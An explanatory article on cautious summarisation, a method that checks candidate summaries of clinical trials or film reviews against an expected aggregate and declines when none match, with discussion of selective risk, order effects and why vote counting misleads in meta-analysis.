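# Cautious summarisation: declining to answer when no candidate summary matches the expected aggregate

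## Summaries that must report an aggregate, and systems that may decline

Cautious summarisation is a method for summarising documents that may disagree with one another. The system writes several summaries and checks whether any of them reports the right overall result on one chosen point, such as whether a treatment works. If none does, it returns nothing. Researchers developed the method with medicine in mind, where a doctor may act on a summary of clinical trials without reading the trials.

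Inhaled antibiotics for cystic fibrosis are a typical case, and the trials do not all agree. *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (Wallace, Saha and colleagues, 2020) reproduces one trial in which patients who inhaled the drug colistin kept better lung function than patients on placebo, and another in which the investigators saw no differences between treatment groups. Reviewers at Cochrane, an international non-profit whose volunteers assess medical evidence, concluded from such trials that the treatment "probably improves lung function and reduces exacerbation rate", but said they could not pool the results into one estimate of the benefit. A neural summariser, working from the abstracts of the same trials, wrote that inhaled antibiotics "are effective in the treatment of" the lung infection. This sentence is fluent and on topic, but it omits the "probably" and the warning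 about pooling, and it makes a claim about curing an infection, whereas the reviewers wrote about lung function.

Sometimes a summary gets the direction of an effect wrong. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) compared the conclusions of AI research agents with those of Cochrane reviews. Asked about bleeding in the brain, one agent wrote that large trials had found no significant gain in survival or recovery from early open surgery. The Cochrane review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may reduce deaths and improve recovery. Open surgery is only one way to remove a clot, so the two statements don't cover quite the same treatments, but a reader who wanted to know whether to operate would get opposite answers from them.

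Such errors are common, though their exact rate is uncertain. A doctor hired by Wallace and colleagues read 100 summaries from each of five systems, using 2020 models, and judged 88 to 97 of each system's summaries fluent but only 34 to 54 in reasonable agreement with Cochrane's conclusion. A second doctor scored agreement more generously on a small sample, so the true level is unclear. In newer work by Jung and colleagues, between 44.8% and 84.0% of conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the Cochrane review. This figure overstates the problem, because each conclusion held a few dozen facts and the contradiction need not concern the main one. A close reading of 20 agent logs is more informative, as 18 showed failures in combining the evidence and only 6 showed failures in finding it. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions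 of Systematic Reviews?*, removed the search step by giving 24 models the same studies that the reviewers had used, and the best model still matched the reviewers' answer only about 62% of the time.

### Shared facts and combined findings

Multi-document summarisation is the task of writing one short text from several sources. Much of the early work dealt with news, where the natural aim is to keep what the sources have in common. If five newspapers report an earthquake, its place and magnitude belong in the summary because all five give them. Sentence fusion is the step that merges similar sentences into one that holds their common content.

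DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, separate this from a harder task, which they call synthesis. Suppose five trials test a drug, and two find a benefit while three find none. The trials share the name of the drug, the illness and perhaps the dose, but they don't agree on whether the drug works. Counting the trials on each side may not settle the question, because one large trial can outweigh several small ones. Film reviews present a milder version of the same problem. On Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects critics' reviews, a staff writer condenses the reviews of each film into a short consensus. The consensus should convey that critics panned *Gigli* and disagreed about *The Fifth Element*, which no single review can show.

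The overall verdict of the critics, or of the trials, is an *aggregate property*, a feature of the whole set of sources that the summary should convey. Shuffling the sources doesn't change it, but removing most of the unfavourable ones should. The usual way to check a summary is to look up each claim in a source, but this doesn't test whether the summary conveys the overall verdict correctly. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) points out that a long research report can present mixed evidence as decisive even when every claim in it has support somewhere.

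Some disagreements between sources should not be averaged. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), a test set of medical questions with several sources each, distinguishes apparent conflicts, which are explained by differences in study conditions, from substantive ones that nobody has reconciled. One of its instructions is to give a single principal conclusion and keep the important opposing findings as limitations. Such a summary therefore needs both a correct aggregate and those opposing findings.

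### The cautious method

DeYoung and colleagues proposed the cautious method in that 2023 paper and published the journal version in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2024. The system first works out the *expected aggregate*, or target, which is the value a correct summary should express, for instance "the trials show a significant effect". It then generates several *candidate* summaries of the same sources, and a separate *measuring model* estimates the value each one expresses. A candidate is a *match* if its estimated value equals a target category, such as effect or no effect, or is within a tolerance of a target number, such as average sentiment. The system returns a matching candidate if there is one and otherwise declines to answer.

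The team tested generating candidate summaries and choosing among them on both film reviews and Cochrane reviews, but let the system decline only on the Cochrane reviews. They gave two reasons. A misleading summary of clinical evidence is something "one would very much prefer not to produce", and the candidates often included one with the expected finding, so a system that could decline would still often produce a summary.

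### Abstention, coverage and selective risk

*Abstention*, or declining, means returning no summary for an input, which here is a whole set of sources. *Coverage* is the share of inputs for which the system returns a summary, and *selective risk* is the error rate among the summaries it returns. *Reliability* is one minus selective risk.

For example, a system might be given ten folders, each containing the trial reports on one treatment. If it summarises all ten and gets the overall finding wrong in three, its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 30%. If it instead declines on four folders, two that it would have got wrong and two that it would have got right, it returns six summaries, one of which is wrong. Its coverage is then 60%, its selective risk is one in six (about 17%), and its reliability is about 83%.

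By declining to answer for four folders, the system withheld two wrong summaries and two good ones. Had it chosen those folders at random, the remaining six summaries would still have been 30% wrong on average, so the improvement comes entirely from its ability to identify the bad summaries. A low selective risk also means little unless coverage is reported with it, because a system that answers for only one easy folder and gets it right has a selective risk of zero.

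### The reject option and its descendants

The idea of a machine that may decline to answer goes back to at least 1957, when C. K. Chow described it for character recognition. A machine reading printed characters could reject a doubtful one and leave it to a person. Chow's rule for using this reject option weighs how bad a mistake would be against how bad a rejection would be.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, credit Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener with the formal theory, which those two published in 2010 under the name selective classification. A selective classifier has two parts. One function, f, assigns a label to an input x. A second, g, takes the value 1 if the system is to release that label and 0 if it is to decline. With E for the average over inputs:

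- coverage = E[g(x)]
- selective risk = E[error of f(x) × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

In the folder example, these come to 6/10 and (1/10)/(6/10). The aim is to make the released answers as accurate as possible while declining no more often than an agreed limit.

The word "cautious" comes from two later papers that DeYoung and colleagues cite. *Delegating Classifiers* (Ferri, Flach and Hernandez-Orallo, 2004) describes a cautious classifier that keeps the examples it can handle and passes the difficult ones to a second classifier, which trains only on those. The second can delegate to a third, and so on. Declining an example here means handing it to another classifier, so every example eventually gets an answer.

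*Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2018) describes a classifier that can decline to answer. An ordinary classifier returns the most probable label given the input, even when the input is unlike anything in the training data. The cautious classifier tests each label separately, checking whether the input looks like a typical member of that class, and returns all the labels that pass. If several pass, the input is ambiguous. If none pass, the classifier returns an empty set, which amounts to declining to answer. The method uses conformal prediction, which, unlike Chow's reject option, guarantees that the set contains the true label with a probability that the user chooses.

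Like this last design, the cautious summariser tests each possible output on its own and declines when none passes. However, it tests for something different, and DeYoung and colleagues' version has no guarantee.

### When the output is text

A classifier picks the one right label from a fixed list, but thousands of different summaries would be acceptable for the same ten trials. Comparing the output word by word with one reference summary is therefore a weak test of accuracy. Wallace and colleagues tested ROUGE, the standard score for word overlap with a reference, and found no significant relation between ROUGE scores and the doctor's ratings of factual agreement. A program also cannot look up whether a summary is correct, as it can for the mathematics problems that Davidov and colleagues use.

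A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, as it writes. These probabilities are commonly combined into perplexity, which rises as the average log-probability per token falls, so low perplexity indicates a confident generator. High perplexity is a poor basis for declining to report an aggregate, because perplexity averages over every token, while the conclusion may depend on one. Suppose a 100-token summary has an average log-probability of −0.5, and at the decisive point the generator gives "improves" seven times the probability of "worsens". Replacing "improves" with "worsens", with everything else held fixed, reverses the conclusion but lowers the average by only about 0.02 and raises perplexity from 1.65 to 1.68. A choice between two synonyms elsewhere could change perplexity as much.

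Training does not fix this, because the usual objective rewards a model for giving high probability to the tokens of the human-written summary and gives no extra weight to the token that carries the verdict. Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization* that the model is also trained on a single reference per input, and so may become confident in particular wordings that do not represent the range of good ones.

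### Two grounds for declining

Researchers have nonetheless had some success with systems that use such scores to decide when to decline. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) called this selective generation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, by analogy with selective prediction in classification. Their summariser, trained on BBC news articles, sometimes summarised CNN articles with only the line "All images are copyrighted". They also measured how closely ranking summaries by perplexity matched human raters' rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement was 0.256 on BBC articles and 0.068 on a set of chat dialogues.

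Ren and colleagues then added a second score, the distance between the system's internal representation of a text and those of its training data. Agreement with the raters rose from 0.300 to 0.415 across all their test sets combined, but on BBC articles alone it did not rise (0.250 against 0.256). The improvement came from detecting unfamiliar material, which helps little when a summariser for clinical trials makes a mistake on an ordinary set of trials.

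Zablotskaia and colleagues kept using log-probability but tried to make it more reliable, for instance by averaging the predictions of ten separately trained models. The summaries left after discarding the least confident ones were generally better, but they judged the effect too weak to change how reliable language models are on a large scale. They also measured quality by ROUGE, so given what Wallace and colleagues found, it is unclear whether the remaining summaries reached the right conclusions.

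A cautious summariser uses a match test instead of an uncertainty score to decide when to decline. An uncertainty score estimates how likely the output is to be poor in general, before anyone has said what the summary is for. The match test takes one named property and compares the value the sources support with the value the text expresses. The two tests can easily give different results. A fluent summary of a familiar kind of trial will pass the uncertainty score but fail the match test if it reports "effective" where the evidence points to no effect. An awkwardly worded summary of trials on a rare disease may fail the uncertainty score but pass the match test.

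The match test requires someone to name the property in advance, obtain a target for it and find a model that can measure it in text, whereas an uncertainty score requires none of these. The match test also checks only the named property, so a summary that correctly reports that a drug is effective still matches if it gets the dose wrong by a factor of ten.

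## How well models report an aggregate without help

Checking summaries against an outside target is worthwhile only if summarisers often get the aggregate wrong without such checks. DeYoung and colleagues ran three tests of this before they proposed the cautious method. In what follows, X is a set of sources, S(X) is the summary a model writes from them, g is the measuring model, and z(X) is the true aggregate, such as the share of critics who liked a film.

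- Agreement: g(S(X)) should be close to z(X).
- Indifference to order: if X′ holds the same sources in a different order, g(S(X′)) should equal g(S(X)).
- Response to the mix: if X′ leaves out some of the sources, g(S(X′)) − g(S(X)) should be close to z(X′) − z(X).

A summariser that wrote "critics were divided" about every film would pass a test that reorders the reviews but fail one that changes their content, because its summary would always be the same. One that wrote from memory of each film's reputation would agree well with the true aggregate until someone changed the reviews.

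### Agreement with the true aggregate

DeYoung and colleagues used about 244,000 critics' reviews of 9,095 films from Rotten Tomatoes, or about 27 per film. The true aggregate was the "Tomatometer" score, the share of a film's reviews that the site's staff count as positive. The medical data came from about 2,600 Cochrane reviews of about 16,500 trials, where the true aggregate was whether the pooled result was statistically significant (p < 0.05). One model estimated the sentiment of each film summary, and another classified whether each medical summary reported a significant effect.

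These experiments used models that are now old. Most of the summarisers, including PRIMERA, a model designed for multi-document summarisation, dated from 2020 to 2022 and needed training on each dataset. The newest was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was given a prompt and one example.

For films, the team reported R², which is roughly the share of the variation in Tomatometer scores that the sentiment of the summaries explains. A perfect score is 1. PRIMERA reached 0.608, the website's own writers 0.697 and GPT-4 0.808. GPT-4 may have beaten the human writers partly because its summaries were longer, averaging 133 tokens to their 31, which gave the measuring model more text to judge.

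The medical results are harder to interpret. GPT-4 had the best macro-averaged F1, which weights "effect" and "no effect" equally, at 0.628 against 0.577 for Cochrane's own conclusions. However, only 31.4% of the reviews in the development set had found a significant effect, so a program that always wrote "no effect" would have been right 68.6% of the time. GPT-4 was right 64.0% of the time. Cochrane's own conclusions scored 68.6%, the same as always writing "no effect", which suggests that measurement errors make all these figures less reliable.

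Polzak and colleagues avoided that problem in their 2025 test, MedEvidence, by having models pick an answer from a list instead of writing a summary. Each of its 284 questions, drawn from 100 Cochrane reviews, is about how an outcome with treatment A compares with the same outcome with treatment B, and the possible answers are "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". For instance, one question compares a device that closes a hole in the heart with drug treatment for preventing strokes. It comes with three studies, and the right answer is "no difference".

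The 24 models were from the early 2025 generation and included OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.1, Meta's Llama 4 and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek V3 scored highest at 62.4% (95% confidence interval about 56% to 68%), just ahead of GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. Models that reason at length before answering did no better overall than those that don't, and increasing model size beyond 70 billion parameters improved scores little.

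DeepSeek V3 was right 92.45% of the time when every source taken alone pointed to the reviewers' answer, but only 41.21% of the time when none did. A review can reach an answer that none of its studies gives in at least two ways. Several small trials may each fall short of significance while their pooled result does not, or all of them may report a benefit while the reviewers judge them too weak to support any conclusion. Repeating what the sources have in common gives the wrong answer in both cases.

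Some of that gap is probably an artefact. Polzak and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 itself one study at a time and used its answers to decide whether each source agreed with the review. If the model misread a trial, that trial would count as disagreeing with the review, and the same misreading would tend to spoil the model's answer to the full question. So the gap mixes failures to read single studies with failures to weigh them against each other, and the published figures do not separate the two.

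Across the 24 models, accuracy was highest when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and lowest when it was "uncertain effect". The models seldom chose "uncertain effect" and tended to pick a more definite answer that looked plausible. Polzak and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to summarise each study's design and grade its evidence, but accuracy still depended heavily on whether the sources agreed with the review. The models were least reliable on the questions where holding back was right, which suggests that a summariser can't be counted on to hold back unprompted.

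Writing a conclusion is harder than picking one. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) gave models the title of a published meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) and the abstracts of the studies it pooled, and asked them to write its conclusion. Three language models then scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one. The models tested were from 2025 and included Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini.

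Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average score across 81 meta-analyses, 3.17, when it had to find the abstracts in a collection of 25,000. It scored 3.16 when given exactly the right abstracts, so its remaining errors can't have come mainly from the search. It scored 2.10 when given only the title.

A score of 3.17 does not convert into an error rate. The judges' scores correlated fairly well with those of human annotators with medical or biological training (0.65 to 0.81, depending on the setting), but the two could easily differ by more than a point on a single conclusion. The set probably also leaves out the hardest cases, because Ha and colleagues kept only the meta-analyses whose conclusions Gemini 2.5 Flash judged could be inferred from the abstracts. This filter may have helped that model in particular.

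### Shuffling the sources

DeYoung and colleagues tested whether the order of the sources affected the summaries by putting each set of sources into 100 random orders and generating a summary from each. For GPT-4, they used ten orders for each of 100 inputs to save money.

With films, they looked at how far the sentiment of each summary lay from the average for that film. If order had no effect, every difference would be zero, but for most models the spread was wide. With medical reviews, they recorded the share p of the orders for which the summary reported a significant effect, and computed the entropy

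H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of the summaries' conclusions is 0 bits when all 100 agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between reporting an effect and reporting none. If 90 report an effect and 10 do not, it is about 0.47 bits. Many models reversed their conclusions when the order of the trials changed.

GPT-4 and two older systems, QT and PlanSum, were less sensitive to input order than most. QT ignores order by design. PlanSum's steadiness on the medical reviews means little, because its accuracy (68.3%) and F1 (0.414) are close to those of a program that always writes "no effect".

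Newer models still show order effects, though the newer tests use simpler tasks. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six open-weight models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. Reversing the order of the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model. Average accuracy was 82.5% with the correct page first and 71.4% with it second.

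The models were small (4 to 14 billion parameters) and differed a lot. Microsoft's Phi-4 dropped from 84.7% to 65.3%, whereas Qwen3.5-9B, the most recent of the six, dropped only from 83.6% to 81.5%. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of 18 models that handle both images and text, similarly found that more capable models changed their answers less often when the order changed, though the best still did so on 13.4% of items.

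Shuffling the sources once before the model reads them does not remove the advantage of coming first. It only changes which source gets that advantage, and the reader cannot tell which one did. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports a test of shuffling on two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, using a method that divides the credit for an answer among the pieces of evidence. On questions with up to four pieces, the first piece still received 59.0% of the credit in one model and 55.2% in the other after shuffling. An equal split among four would give it 25%.

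### Changing the mix

For the third test, DeYoung and colleagues took films with mixed reviews and deleted 10% of the positive reviews, then 20%, and so on up to all of them, while keeping the negative ones. They then did the same with the negative reviews, keeping the positive ones. Suppose a film has ten positive and ten negative reviews. Deleting half of the positive ones lowers the share of positive reviews from 50% to 33% (five out of fifteen), so the summary should become noticeably less positive.

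Most of the summaries moved too little. Plotted against the share of positive reviews, the sentiment of the human-written summaries rose with a slope of about 1 across films, while the models' slopes were generally flatter. Their summaries tended to jump between clearly favourable and clearly unfavourable, and it took a large change in the reviews to tip them from one to the other. R² also changed:

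| Summariser | R², original reviews | R², altered mix |
|---|---|---|
| AceSum | 0.158 | 0.177 |
| QT | 0.592 | 0.634 |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.572 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.457 |

On films, the substantial drop in performance that DeYoung and colleagues describe occurred mostly in GPT-4. The other systems changed little, and several improved slightly. They faced the same kind of deletions, so it is hard to explain GPT-4's drop by saying the altered sets were more difficult.

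DeYoung and colleagues could only speculate about the cause. One of their guesses was that GPT-4 had memorised the published summaries during training. The prompt included the film's title, which gives this guess some support. A model that had read about *Gigli* could have called it a disaster whatever reviews came with it. If GPT-4 did rely on memory, some of the 0.808 reflects that, and it was worse at synthesis than the first test suggested. Running the experiment without the titles would have helped to settle this, but the team did not do so.

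Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, found that models answered questions about systematic reviews more accurately when the reviews were highly cited. They took this as a sign that the models had absorbed the findings of influential work more reliably. GPT-5 beat the much smaller GPT-4o-mini by only 2% to 6% on these questions. Recall is useful until a new trial overturns the old conclusion. After that, a summary written from memory will still read fluently but will be wrong, and comparing it with an aggregate calculated from the current sources could expose the error.

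DeYoung and colleagues ran a medical version of the deletion test on 139 reviews whose trials conflicted. They ranked the trials by effect size, weighted by precision, and removed enough of them to change whether the pooled result was significant. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 53.0%, and its F1 from 0.628 to 0.511. PlanSum's accuracy rose to 74.1% with an F1 of only 0.442, as expected if most of the altered sets showed no effect and PlanSum kept reporting none.

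Ha and colleagues made a much cruder change in the MedMeta experiments. They reversed every factual claim in the abstracts before giving them to the models, so that a drug that had worked now appeared not to. Every model's average score fell to about 1 out of 5, below its score when given only the title. The models had drawn coherent conclusions from the false claims. BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, barely changed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 0.855 with the true abstracts and 0.845 with the reversed ones.

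Ha and colleagues treat this as a serious weakness, since a careful doctor would notice that something was wrong. As a test of synthesis, though, the result is closer to a pass, because the sources changed completely and the summaries changed with them, as the third test requires. The result does not show how models respond when only a few of the sources change. The cautious method would still release the false summary, because a target calculated from the reversed abstracts would also be reversed and the summary would match it.

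### Results from late 2026

The newest frontier result comes from a continuing test that Jung and colleagues run on Cochrane reviews. Agents search for the evidence themselves, while a filter hides the review and anything published after it. The team breaks each conclusion into single facts and computes an F1 score from the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions, and the share of the reviewers' facts that the agent's conclusion includes. The best system in the original round scored 0.337, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol later reached 0.411. The reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95 by the same method.

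That is progress, but F1 is only a loose guide to whether the verdict was right. A two-line conclusion with the correct verdict would score poorly because of everything it left out, so models may have improved more on the verdict than on F1. In the original round, GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 from memory alone and 0.300 when it could search but not see the review, so access to the underlying studies did not help it.

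Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, reports the direction of the effect separately. Gumus tested four open-weight agents, small enough to run on one laptop, on 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. When the agents were free to find the review, they missed the direction of the effect in only 3% to 7% of attempts. Nearly all of these misses occurred when the agent had not read the review. When agents never retrieved it, 20% of their answers had the direction wrong, though these questions may also have been harder.

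When Gumus hid the review, the agents' average scores on the same questions fell from 0.82–0.88 to 0.32–0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of this fall came from missing answers and incomplete ones rather than wrong verdicts. In 43 of 160 attempts, the agent ran out of messages while still searching and never answered. The answers agents did give almost always lacked the pooled estimate, which may be impossible to reconstruct from abstracts. In a sample of failed answers, agents understated the certainty of the evidence far more often than they overstated it.

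When agents had read the review, their usual fault was instead to overstate the effect. Cochrane grades the certainty of evidence from high to very low and words its findings to match, so a treatment "may" help when certainty is low and "probably" helps when it is moderate. These agents stated the effect more strongly than its grade allowed in 18% of their answers. Most answers that lost marks for wording named an acceptable grade but left out the hedge it called for.

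Outside medicine there is less evidence, and it is a little older. Shafqat, Patterson and Liss (2026), in *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM on 244 documents about AI and work, ranging from research papers to news stories. The systems extracted titles and sources well, but their performance fell most when they had to interpret and combine documents, and experts still had to step in there. For opinions, the newest model in the film experiment is still GPT-4 from 2023, and neither Jung and colleagues nor Gumus repeated the deletion test.

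An agent that can find and read a recent review now rarely gets the direction of an effect wrong, so an outside check on direction alone would catch few errors. The check is still valuable when no such review exists and the model has to weigh conflicting trials itself, which is the situation the cautious method was designed for. It would also have to measure more than DeYoung and colleagues' version does, because a measuring model that classifies summaries only as "effect" or "no effect" would accept one that says a drug works when the reviewers wrote that it may work.

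## The expected aggregate that a summary ought to match

DeYoung and colleagues tested unaided models on cases where someone had already worked out the right answer. A system that summarises new sources has to work out the expected aggregate itself. If it gets the aggregate wrong, it will reject accurate summaries and may release an inaccurate one.

The formal definition has two parts. Each source j carries a value zⱼ of the property in question, such as how much one critic liked the film. A function G then combines the values of all n sources into a single target z:

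z = G(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ)

DeYoung and colleagues take G to be a weighted mean, (1/n) Σ αⱼzⱼ, where αⱼ is the weight of source j. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary average. A separate measuring model, g, estimates a value from a single text.

### Three choices of G

For films, the simplest choice is the fraction of positive reviews, as in the Tomatometer. Here zⱼ is 1 if the critic liked the film and 0 otherwise, and all reviews have the same weight. Another choice is the mean sentiment, where zⱼ can be anywhere from 0 (hated it) to 1 (loved it).

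The fraction of positive reviews and the mean sentiment can give opposite impressions of a film. Suppose six critics give a film a mild 0.6 and four give it a scathing 0.1. Most critics liked it, since 60% of the reviews are positive, but the mean sentiment is 0.40, which is unfavourable. Both figures are correct, and which one a filmgoer needs depends on whether they want to know how many critics liked the film or how much the critics liked it.

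DeYoung and colleagues set the target for each film as the fraction of its reviews that were positive, but their measuring model scored the strength of the sentiment in each candidate summary. If every critic mildly liked a film, the target would be 1, while an accurate summary might score only 0.65. A system that picks the closest candidate would choose the most enthusiastic one. Across all films the two scales agree fairly well, since the sentiment of the human-written summaries rose roughly one for one with the share of positive reviews. The mismatch should matter most for films on which the critics agreed without feeling strongly.

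For clinical trials, the usual choice of G is the pooled effect from a meta-analysis. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, give the commonest formula. With Yⱼ for the effect that trial j estimated and SEⱼ for its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in that estimate):

pooled effect = Σ(Yⱼ / SEⱼ²) / Σ(1 / SEⱼ²)

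Large trials have small standard errors, so they get more weight. DeYoung and colleagues' true medical target is whether the pooled effect was significant, which depends on a weighted mean of effect sizes rather than a mean of the individual trials' verdicts.

Weights can also be based on something other than precision. Zhao, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Eligibility-Aware Evidence Synthesis*, gave more weight to trials whose entry criteria resembled those of a chosen target trial. They tried this on side effects of the cancer drug olaparib in four trials. The conventional risk ratio was 2.18 (95% confidence interval 1.71 to 2.79), and theirs was 1.97 (1.76 to 2.20). This difference would not change a yes-or-no target, but it would change a numerical one. With a tolerance of 0.1, a summary that reported a ratio of 2.2 would match the conventional figure but not the new one. The new interval is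 also much narrower, which is surprising because weighting by precision normally keeps intervals narrow. Even so, the example shows that the right target depends on which patients the reader has in mind.

Each target also applies to only one question, but a review often answers several. In *M3*, a dataset of reviews on eye diseases, Otmakhova, Verspoor and colleagues (2022) quote a conclusion that the drugs bevacizumab and ranibizumab had equivalent effects on eyesight after a year, but that bevacizumab carried a higher risk of serious side effects. "Effect" and "no effect" are both correct labels for that sentence, depending on the outcome, so they split such sentences and labelled each outcome separately.

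### Estimating the target from the texts

To estimate the target for a film, DeYoung and colleagues had a classifier label each review positive or negative and took the proportion of positive labels. This worked reasonably well. When they used the estimate to choose among candidate summaries from the summariser PRIMERA, the R² between the sentiment of the chosen summaries and the Tomatometer was 0.749, compared with 0.890 when they used the *oracle target*, the true Tomatometer score. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.814 and 0.914.

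For the medical reviews, the target was the majority verdict across the trials. Each verdict came from RobotReviewer, a program that predicts from a trial's description whether the trial reports a significant effect. RobotReviewer also scored the candidate summaries.

One of their own examples shows how fragile this can be. A Cochrane review of ibuprofen for children's migraine had two trials. RobotReviewer labelled one "significant difference" and the other "no significant difference", although that trial's abstract said that children improved twice as often with ibuprofen as with placebo. The labels were tied, with no majority for an effect, but the meta-analysis of the two trials found a significant difference. RobotReviewer also labelled Cochrane's own conclusion, that ibuprofen "appears to improve pain freedom", as reporting no significant difference. A system with "no effect" as its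 target would have accepted that conclusion, but only because both the target and the conclusion's label were wrong.

### Why counting significant trials misleads

The majority verdict can be wrong even when the program reads every trial correctly. Statisticians call this procedure vote counting, and Becker (2007) describes it in *Multivariate Meta-Analysis*. A reviewer counts the studies with significant results for a hypothesis, those with significant results against it and those with non-significant results, then takes the largest group as the verdict. Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin found a serious flaw in this method in 1980.

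Suppose five trials each estimate that a treatment has an effect of 0.30, with a standard error of 0.20. Each estimate is 1.5 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.13, so none of the trials is significant. A vote count is therefore 5 to 0 for no effect. When the trials are pooled, each has a weight of 1/0.20² = 25, and the weights add up to 125. The pooled effect is still 0.30, but its standard error is 1/√125, or about 0.09. The pooled estimate is 3.35 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.0008, so it is significant.

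A system that took the vote as its target would reject every candidate that correctly reported a benefit. If it generated five candidates and all were correct, it would decline to answer. If four were correct and the fifth wrongly said that the treatment had no effect, it would release the fifth, because only that one matched the incorrect target.

Five trials that each estimated an effect of exactly zero, with the same standard error, would get the same five labels as the trials in this example, and "no significant effect" would be the right verdict for them. No rule based only on the labels can give the right answer for both sets of trials, because the labels don't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

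More evidence can make the vote worse. Song and Tseng (2014), in *Hypothesis setting and order statistic for robust genomic meta-analysis*, explain why. As studies accumulate, the share of them that are significant settles at the power of a single study, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect. If that is below the share needed to win the vote, the vote becomes ever more certain to miss the effect. Suppose the true effect is 0.30 and every trial has a standard error of 0.20, so that each has a 32% chance of a significant result. The chances of detecting the effect are then:

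| Number of trials | Majority vote | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 5 | 19% | 92% |
| 25 | 3% | over 99.9% |

The right-hand column assumes that all the trials estimate the same underlying effect. *Power analysis for random‐effects meta‐analysis* proves that, under this assumption, pooling the trials always gives more power than any single trial.

Vote-counting can also err the other way. *Why vote-counting is bad* describes two very small studies that find large effects, followed by a serious one that finds an effect close to zero. The vote is 2 to 1 for an effect, but the two small studies had only 50 participants in total and the third had 550.

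McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, call vote counting by statistical significance "unacceptable". Their main objection is that it treats a study too small to detect a benefit as if it had shown that there was none. They do accept counting votes by the direction of each effect, regardless of significance. In an invented example, 15 trials compare midwife-led maternity care with other kinds. Only 4 are significant, so a vote by significance goes 11 to 4 against midwife-led care. But of the 12 trials that give a direction, 10 favour it. A sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would land at least that unevenly, gives p = 0.039.

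Voting by direction would fix the worst of the error in the five-trial example, because all five effects point the same way. It still could not show that the effect was significant, because five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way about 6% of the time (p = 0.06). The Cochrane reviews in DeYoung and colleagues' test set had fewer than seven trials on average, so this limit would often apply.

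The direction vote can also mislead when many studies have no clear direction. *The effect direction plot revisited* gives a hypothetical example of 20 studies, of which 8 are positive, 1 is negative and 11 have conflicting findings. The sign test drops the 11 and gives p = 0.04 for the remaining 8-to-1 split, which looks like good evidence even though most of the studies had conflicting findings.

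### The case for the vote as a cheap proxy

The vote's main advantage is that it needs little information. To pool trials, a system needs an effect size and a standard error from each, on a common scale. An abstract may not include these, but it is much more likely to report whether the result was significant. Bushman and Wang (2009), in *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, agree that the conventional vote is crude and flawed, but they defend more refined versions for studies that report too little to calculate an effect size. They would use votes only for these studies and combine them with effect sizes from the others.

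A cautious summariser also needs less accuracy from the vote than a reviewer would. The reader never sees the vote, which only has to help choose among a handful of candidates and can do so without being right every time. DeYoung and colleagues' results give this some support. Choosing by majority vote raised the F1 score against the true meta-analysis result by 0.025 to 0.135 for all 13 systems they tried it on.

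It is hard to say how much of that gain came from the vote being right. The higher scores cover only the reviews for which the system returned a summary, and these may have been easier. A bias towards "no effect" also does less harm on this dataset than it would elsewhere, because about two-thirds of the reviews found no significant effect.

The vote is a fair proxy when there are a few large trials, each able to detect the effect by itself, but a poor one when there are many small trials, which is when a doctor can learn least from reading any single trial. The argument that pooling takes too much work is also weaker than it was in 2023. Zhao and colleagues' system uses a language model to extract each trial's details and ordinary code to pool them, so the arithmetic at least is reliable. A sensible compromise would be to pool wherever the numbers are available and use a vote on direction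 for the rest.

### Disagreement that a mean conceals

Even a correct mean can leave out what the reader most needs to know. Suppose 20 critics review each of two films. The first film gets ten scores of 0.55 and ten of 0.45, so everyone found it middling. The second gets ten scores of 0.95 and ten of 0.05, so half the critics loved it and half loathed it. Both films have 50% positive reviews and a mean sentiment of 0.50.

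"A passable film that few will remember" summarises the first film's reviews well but not the second's. Yet if the measuring model scores that sentence at 0.5, the summary matches the target for both. DeYoung and colleagues write that a film's consensus should reflect "the mean and range of sentiment", but their target includes only the mean. Adding the standard deviation would separate the two films, since it is 0.05 for the first and 0.45 for the second. The measuring model would then also have to estimate how much disagreement a summary conveys, which a model that returns a single sentiment score cannot do.

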